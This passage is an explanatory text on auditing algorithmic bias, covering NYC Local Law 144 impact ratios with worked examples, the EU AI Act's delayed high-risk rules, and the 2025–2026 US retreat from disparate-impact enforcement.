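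The journalists had to trust the city not to send wrong or invented numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and their results largely matched the city's internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, for example, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

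An auditor can catch some errors from the totals alone. If every applicant has a recorded gender and citizenship, the wrong flags for men and women should add up to the same number as those for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, although carefully fabricated figures would also pass this check.

Totals can also hide how a group was treated if nobody asked about that group. For example, to catch the lender that refused all ten women in group B, an auditor would have to request the total for that combination, which would reveal that each of the ten was refused.

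### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but either of them may hire and pay the auditor.

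The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = category's selection rate / highest selection rate of any category

The four-fifths rule uses this ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum for it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the audit requirement and can keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

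Suppose an employer made the same decisions about 1,000 job applicants as the lender that refused all ten women in group B:

| Category | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, group A | 150 of 310 | 48.4% | 0.92 |
| Women, group A | 250 of 490 | 51.0% | 0.97 |
| Men, group B | 100 of 190 | 52.6% | 1.00 |
| Women, group B | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 |

Because the law covers combinations of sex and ethnicity, the audit can reveal a problem that separate tests would miss. But the city's rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these ten women make up 1%. The summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

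If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the overall median. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 people apply from each of groups A and B, and 250 in each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and they all belong to group A, nobody from group B gets an interview.

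The calculation also leaves out age and disability. Because it doesn't use job performance, it can't show whether a tool identifies good workers equally well in every group.

Few employers appear to have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 (about 5%) and the required notices for 13. These counts cannot establish the compliance rate, because the law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may not use such a tool.

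In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported in an audit that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The low number is unsurprising because an applicant who never received a notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

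### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, which makes it harder for each to blame the other. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, and some systems that control access to public services among the high-risk uses. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. In its 2026 amendments, the EU acknowledged that deployers can also cause such biases.

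Unlike Local Law 144, the Act does not specify a fairness calculation, so one provider could test for equalized odds and another for demographic parity. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, providers assess their own compliance, which makes this a first-party audit. But authorities can demand documents and data, and most violations of the high-risk rules carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

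None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as lending and hiring, were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they now start on December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I start on August 2, 2028.

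Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The Commission asked Europe's standards organizations for them in May 2023, but the organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. The law presumes that a system that conforms to the standards meets the corresponding requirements, so a standard on bias could settle much of what the Act leaves open.

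### Disparate impact in the United States

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, intentionally treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms a group without adequate justification. The diploma requirement at Duke Power is the classic example of disparate impact. Even a justified rule can be illegal if an employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

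This last step suits machine learning because developers can often find such an alternative. In the health care case, changing the label reduced the bias. That bias could arise without anyone intending it, so a law that covered only intentional discrimination would probably not have applied to it.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), the order emphasizes that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". Hardt and colleagues' "equal opportunity" criterion has a similar name, but it also compares outcomes, by measuring how often qualified people in each group are selected.

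The largest change so far is in lending. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test for disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never before taken the position that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21.

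Under this rule, the CFPB would be unlikely to act against the lender in the running example over its selection rates of 50% and 32%. A bank that scored postcodes in order to exclude group B would still be discriminating intentionally, but someone would have to prove its intent.

The rule may not survive in court. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organizations sued to overturn it, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such suit. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

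Other agencies have moved in the same direction:

- **Federally funded programs:** the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).
- **Housing:** HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its rules and leave the question to the courts. In August HUD still described this as a proposal, and proposed a similar change for organizations that receive its funding.
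- **Consumer protection:** the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

In employment, AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is shifting its focus from disparate impact to intentional discrimination. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the plan to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, so on that schedule the guidelines still apply in December 2026. The EEOC's action would not change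 how other agencies use them.

These changes affect what agencies enforce, but an executive order can't repeal a law. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer. According to NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims. But private plaintiffs have fewer resources than a federal agency, and they may not know that an algorithm rejected them or how it treated other applicants.

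They may soon have less data as well. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organizations count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity. Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1 report, so New York City might have to define its own.
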